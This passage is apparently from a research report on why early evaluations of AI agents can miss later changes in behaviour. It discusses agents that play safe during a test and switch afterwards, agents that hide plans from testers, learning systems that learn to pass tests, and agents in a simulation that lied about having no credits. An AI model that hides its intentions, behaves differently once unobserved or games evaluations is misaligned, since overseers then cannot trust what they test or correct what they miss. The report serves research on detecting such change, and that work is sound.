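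Discount factors are also hard to infer, even for an agent with a single goal and known rewards. *Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes how the range from 0 to 1 divides into finitely many intervals, with the same set of optimal policies throughout each one. For the courier, the only boundary is at 15/22, or about 0.68. Testers who see a worn bicycle go for service can conclude that the factor is at least that high, but they can't tell 0.7 from 0.999, because both lead to the same behaviour. They therefore can't use this setting alone to get the value of r that they need for their window.

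They can learn more by changing the setting. If a worn bicycle earned 7 a week, the courier would service it only with a discount factor above 0.81, and if it earned 8, only with a factor above 0.95. A courier who services at 7 but rides on at 8 must therefore have a factor between 0.81 and 0.95. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that comparing agents that have the same reward but different discount rates or dynamics can also narrow down that reward. In one of its examples, each of two agents behaves in a way that fits a line of possible rewards. If the lines cross, only the reward at the crossing point fits both agents.

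Testers can distinguish even the two agents with identical records by changing the stakes. If the fast action earned 8 instead of 1 at step 0 only, the safe-then-fast agent would take it and delay its permanent switch until step 22, while the agent with a budget of zero would refuse. The test is much weaker for agents with small but nonzero budgets. One fast action at step 0 uses 1 unit of budget, so an agent with a budget of 0.01 can take it in at most one run in a hundred, however large the reward.

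### Stated plans and early acts

Testers can also ask an agent what it intends to do. How well the answer predicts its later behavior depends on whether the agent keeps to its plans.

At step 0 of the work-and-play example, a committed agent and a replanning agent both plan to play now and work at every later step. The committed agent follows this plan, so the plan predicts all its later actions correctly and its first action predicts them all wrongly. The replanning agent plays forever, so its later actions match its first action instead of its plan.

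In that example, testers can tell the agents apart at step 1. The safe-then-fast example is harder because a replanning agent with a fresh budget at every step also plays safe for the first 15 steps. But testers can ask each agent for its plan at steps 0 and 5. At step 0, both agents plan to go fast for certain from step 16. At step 5, the committed agent still plans to switch at step 16, while the replanning agent now plans to switch at step 21. A planned switch that keeps moving later is a sign of replanning, and testers can see it before either agent has done anything unusual.

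This method works only if the agent has a plan and reports it truthfully. An agent that expects testers to reject it for planning to go fast has a reason to hide the plan, unless the testers make its answer binding. Language models' accounts of themselves are often unreliable, so agreement between two answers is weaker evidence than it would be for the agents in these examples.

### Running the whole task

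The most direct remedy is to test the agent for as long as it will be in use. If a job lasts 1,000 steps, a 1,000-step test will include a switch in behavior whether it happens at step 16 or step 600.

The main limit is the money and time needed to run the agent and read the results. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) examined a single run in which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 had to produce a machine-learning paper. The run generated 13 million tokens, 89 per cent of them in work the main agent delegated to 79 sub-agents. Long runs can also be repeated only a few times. If ten full runs pass without an incident, the true rate could still be as high as 26 per cent of runs, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

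Pilditch and colleagues built software that places an agent's actions, token use and delegated tasks on one timeline, with links to the original record. A reviewer could use the timeline to look for a change in behaviour and check what happened just before it. The software can't make up for too few runs, and the language models that label the agent's activities can be wrong. Also, no test can cover all of a deployment that has no planned end.

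A long test may also show that an agent gets worse without showing why. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that has to make four independent repairs and succeeds at each with probability 0.8. It should complete all four in 0.8⁴ ≈ 41 per cent of runs, even if the last repair is no harder for it than the first. If it completes all four in only 10 per cent of runs, something about the long run has lowered its success rate. The paper calls the logarithm of the ratio of the predicted rate to the observed rate the horizon residual, which here is ln(0.41/0.10) ≈ 1.41.

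They also break the residual down by stage, which could help show when a change occurred. But an early error may do damage only later, so the problem may have begun before the stage where success first falls.

In the ChainSWE benchmark, agents had to fix a series of bugs in the same software. They fixed 58.9 per cent when each bug came with a correct version of the earlier code, but only 36.5 per cent when they had to build on their own earlier changes. On SWE-Milestone, agents scored roughly 80 per cent or more on separate tasks and at most 38 per cent on continuous work. The SWE-Milestone comparison exaggerates the effect of a long run because the separate scores have not been combined into a prediction for the whole.

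These results are good evidence that short tests from a clean start can mislead. They are not evidence that agents plan to switch behavior, because an agent with a stationary policy would also do worse later if its earlier mistakes left it with worse code. The benchmarks also measure agents' ability to do the work, whereas the safe-then-fast agent is able to go fast from the beginning but chooses not to.

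### Starting late and moving the clock

A quicker remedy is to put the agent directly into a late situation and set its clock to match. If the safe-then-fast agent believes it is at step 20, it goes fast immediately, so the testers don't have to run the first 20 steps.

Testers have to change everything the agent uses to keep time. An agent that stores its remaining budget instead of the date would ignore a new date. If its stored budget were still 2, it would play safe for another 15 steps. With a language-model agent, the calendar, diary entries and length of the conversation may all need to agree, and the agent may count time from a point that the testers haven't thought of.

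The late situation must also be one that could arise in a real run. The theorem about switching times limits an optimal agent only in states it has some chance of reaching, so the agent's behaviour in any other state may reveal nothing about its behaviour in deployment. Peng and colleagues raise a related problem for coding tests. Testers usually build a late checkpoint from a reference solution, but an agent might have solved the earlier stages in a different, equally valid way that doesn't fit the checkpoint. The checkpoint may also give the agent information it would have had to find for itself.

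Testers could avoid some of these problems by saving real late states from long runs, although they would first have to pay for those runs. They would still need to test the agent with both the original history and a cleaned-up one. In the goal-drift experiments, some models behaved differently after taking over another agent's record, so starting an agent from a late state can change its behaviour for reasons unrelated to time.

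### How much the first week predicted in Emergence World

Akkil and colleagues are more optimistic and conclude that predicting long-run outcomes from a short early period looks feasible. In their 15-day simulation, the running totals of crimes in the five towns diverged within the first week, and they judge that the final outcomes were "essentially fixed" by then.

The result shows that early differences can last, but it is a weak test of prediction. The researchers saw the pattern after the runs had ended and did not make forecasts beforehand. The comparison also covers only five towns, with one published run each. An observer who knew which model was in each town, and how it had behaved in an earlier run, might have predicted the same outcomes without watching the first week. In the Grok town, the outcome was settled early because every agent was dead within four days.

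Extrapolation would also have worked better in some towns than in others. The crime rate in the Gemini town was nearly constant, so the first week predicted the second well. In the mixed town, projecting the early rate forward would have predicted far too many crimes, because the total levelled off. An early test would similarly misjudge the agent that goes fast for ten steps and then plays safe.

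Akkil and colleagues describe differences that began on the first day as small variations in how agents used tools and communicated, then grew over time. Testers can look for early signs of that kind of change, but a committed agent waiting for step 16 need not show any.

### Testing again after release

Testers can keep checking for a change instead of predicting it. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an agent that conducts live job interviews by voice and video. Between March and August 2026, human reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches, roughly one every two weeks.

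A stricter reviewer joined in May and scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first reviewer. Zhang and Esposito corrected for this difference and found that the agent's overall score rose by 0.53 standard deviations over the period, whereas the raw scores showed almost no trend. Serious failures rose from 2.8 per cent of interviews to 6.3 per cent in May, then fell to 2.5 per cent. Complaints about interviews fell by about 10 per cent a month relative to complaints about technical problems, which supports the reviewers' assessment that the agent improved.

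The largest jump came around 1 June, seven weeks after the most recent recorded release. Zhang and Esposito couldn't determine the cause. The firm might have changed something without recording it, the supplier might have updated the underlying model without changing its name, or a different group of people might have applied for jobs.

One estimate of how quickly an old evaluation loses its value treats the unexplained movement in scores as random. The standard deviation of that movement is 0.086 after one week and grows with the square root of time. After about five weeks, the total uncertainty reaches 0.20 standard deviations, as large as the change around the firm's biggest release. The five-week figure is very rough, with a range of 1 to 21 weeks, and most of the movement came in a few sudden steps. A planned switch would also be a sudden step, so a long period of stable scores would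 not make it less likely.

Repeated tests therefore limit how long a change in behavior can go unnoticed, but they don't prevent the change. If testers check the safe-then-fast agent every ten steps, it may go fast nearly ten times before they find out. That delay may be acceptable if the result is a poor interview, but not if it is an irreversible accident. The tests also help only if someone acts on the results. The interview firm received new findings about every two weeks but changed its production system only three times in five months.

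Testers also have to check agents that have been running for a long time. A fresh copy starts at step 0, even if the developer released the model a year ago, so monthly tests of fresh copies would show the safe-then-fast agent playing safe every time. The interview study would also miss such a switch if the agent counted time from the start of a job that lasted longer than one interview.

### Systems that go on learning

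A system may also change after release because it is still learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) presents a hypothetical coding assistant whose network changes whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Some users object when it refuses a request, and many of them have legitimate reasons. Over thousands of conversations, the assistant learns to refuse less often, so an evaluation done before its release no longer describes its behavior.

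This affects early tests in the same way as a planned switch, but for a different reason. The safe-then-fast agent follows a fixed rule that includes the step number, while the coding assistant's rule changes in response to what happens. Moving the clock forward can reveal the first agent's later behaviour but not the assistant's, because the assistant hasn't yet had the conversations that will change its rule.

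The remedies differ for the same reason. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a system may move from its tested state before it is evaluated again. It also proposes logging what the system has learned and setting a period for which each evaluation is valid. A limit on changes to the network would not detect the safe-then-fast agent, because its network can stay unchanged after the test. A period of validity could help with both problems if it ended before the switch.

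A further risk of continuous testing is that a learning system also learns from the tests, so it may learn to pass them instead of learning to behave safely.

### Limits that apply from every later point

The remaining remedy is to change what the agent may do, so that its early behaviour becomes a better guide to its later behaviour. In the safe-then-fast example, if the expected discounted cost had to stay within 2 when measured from every later step as well as from the start, the agent would go fast with probability 0.2 at every step. A 15-step test would then have a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one fast action, and the rate of fast actions would be the same during the test as after it.

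Testers would still have to establish that the agent obeys the rule, since an agent that ignores it could also behave well for 15 steps. Behaviour can also change without breaking the rule. With the discount factors swapped, the agent goes fast for ten steps and then plays safe, which satisfies such a rule, but early tests would still misjudge the agent.

Designers can enforce a limit from outside the agent rather than rely on its goals. Akkil and colleagues recommend software that checks certain conditions before letting an agent use a tool. Such software could block a fast action at step 16 as reliably as at step 0, whatever the agent had planned.

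This protection covers only actions that the software can recognise. In the Emergence World town where every agent ran on Claude, no agent punched anyone, stole or committed arson, all of which required special tools. But credit records confirmed 18 cases of deception, nearly all by agents that claimed to have no credits left when they asked others for help. They made these claims in ordinary messages, which a check on those tools would not have stopped.
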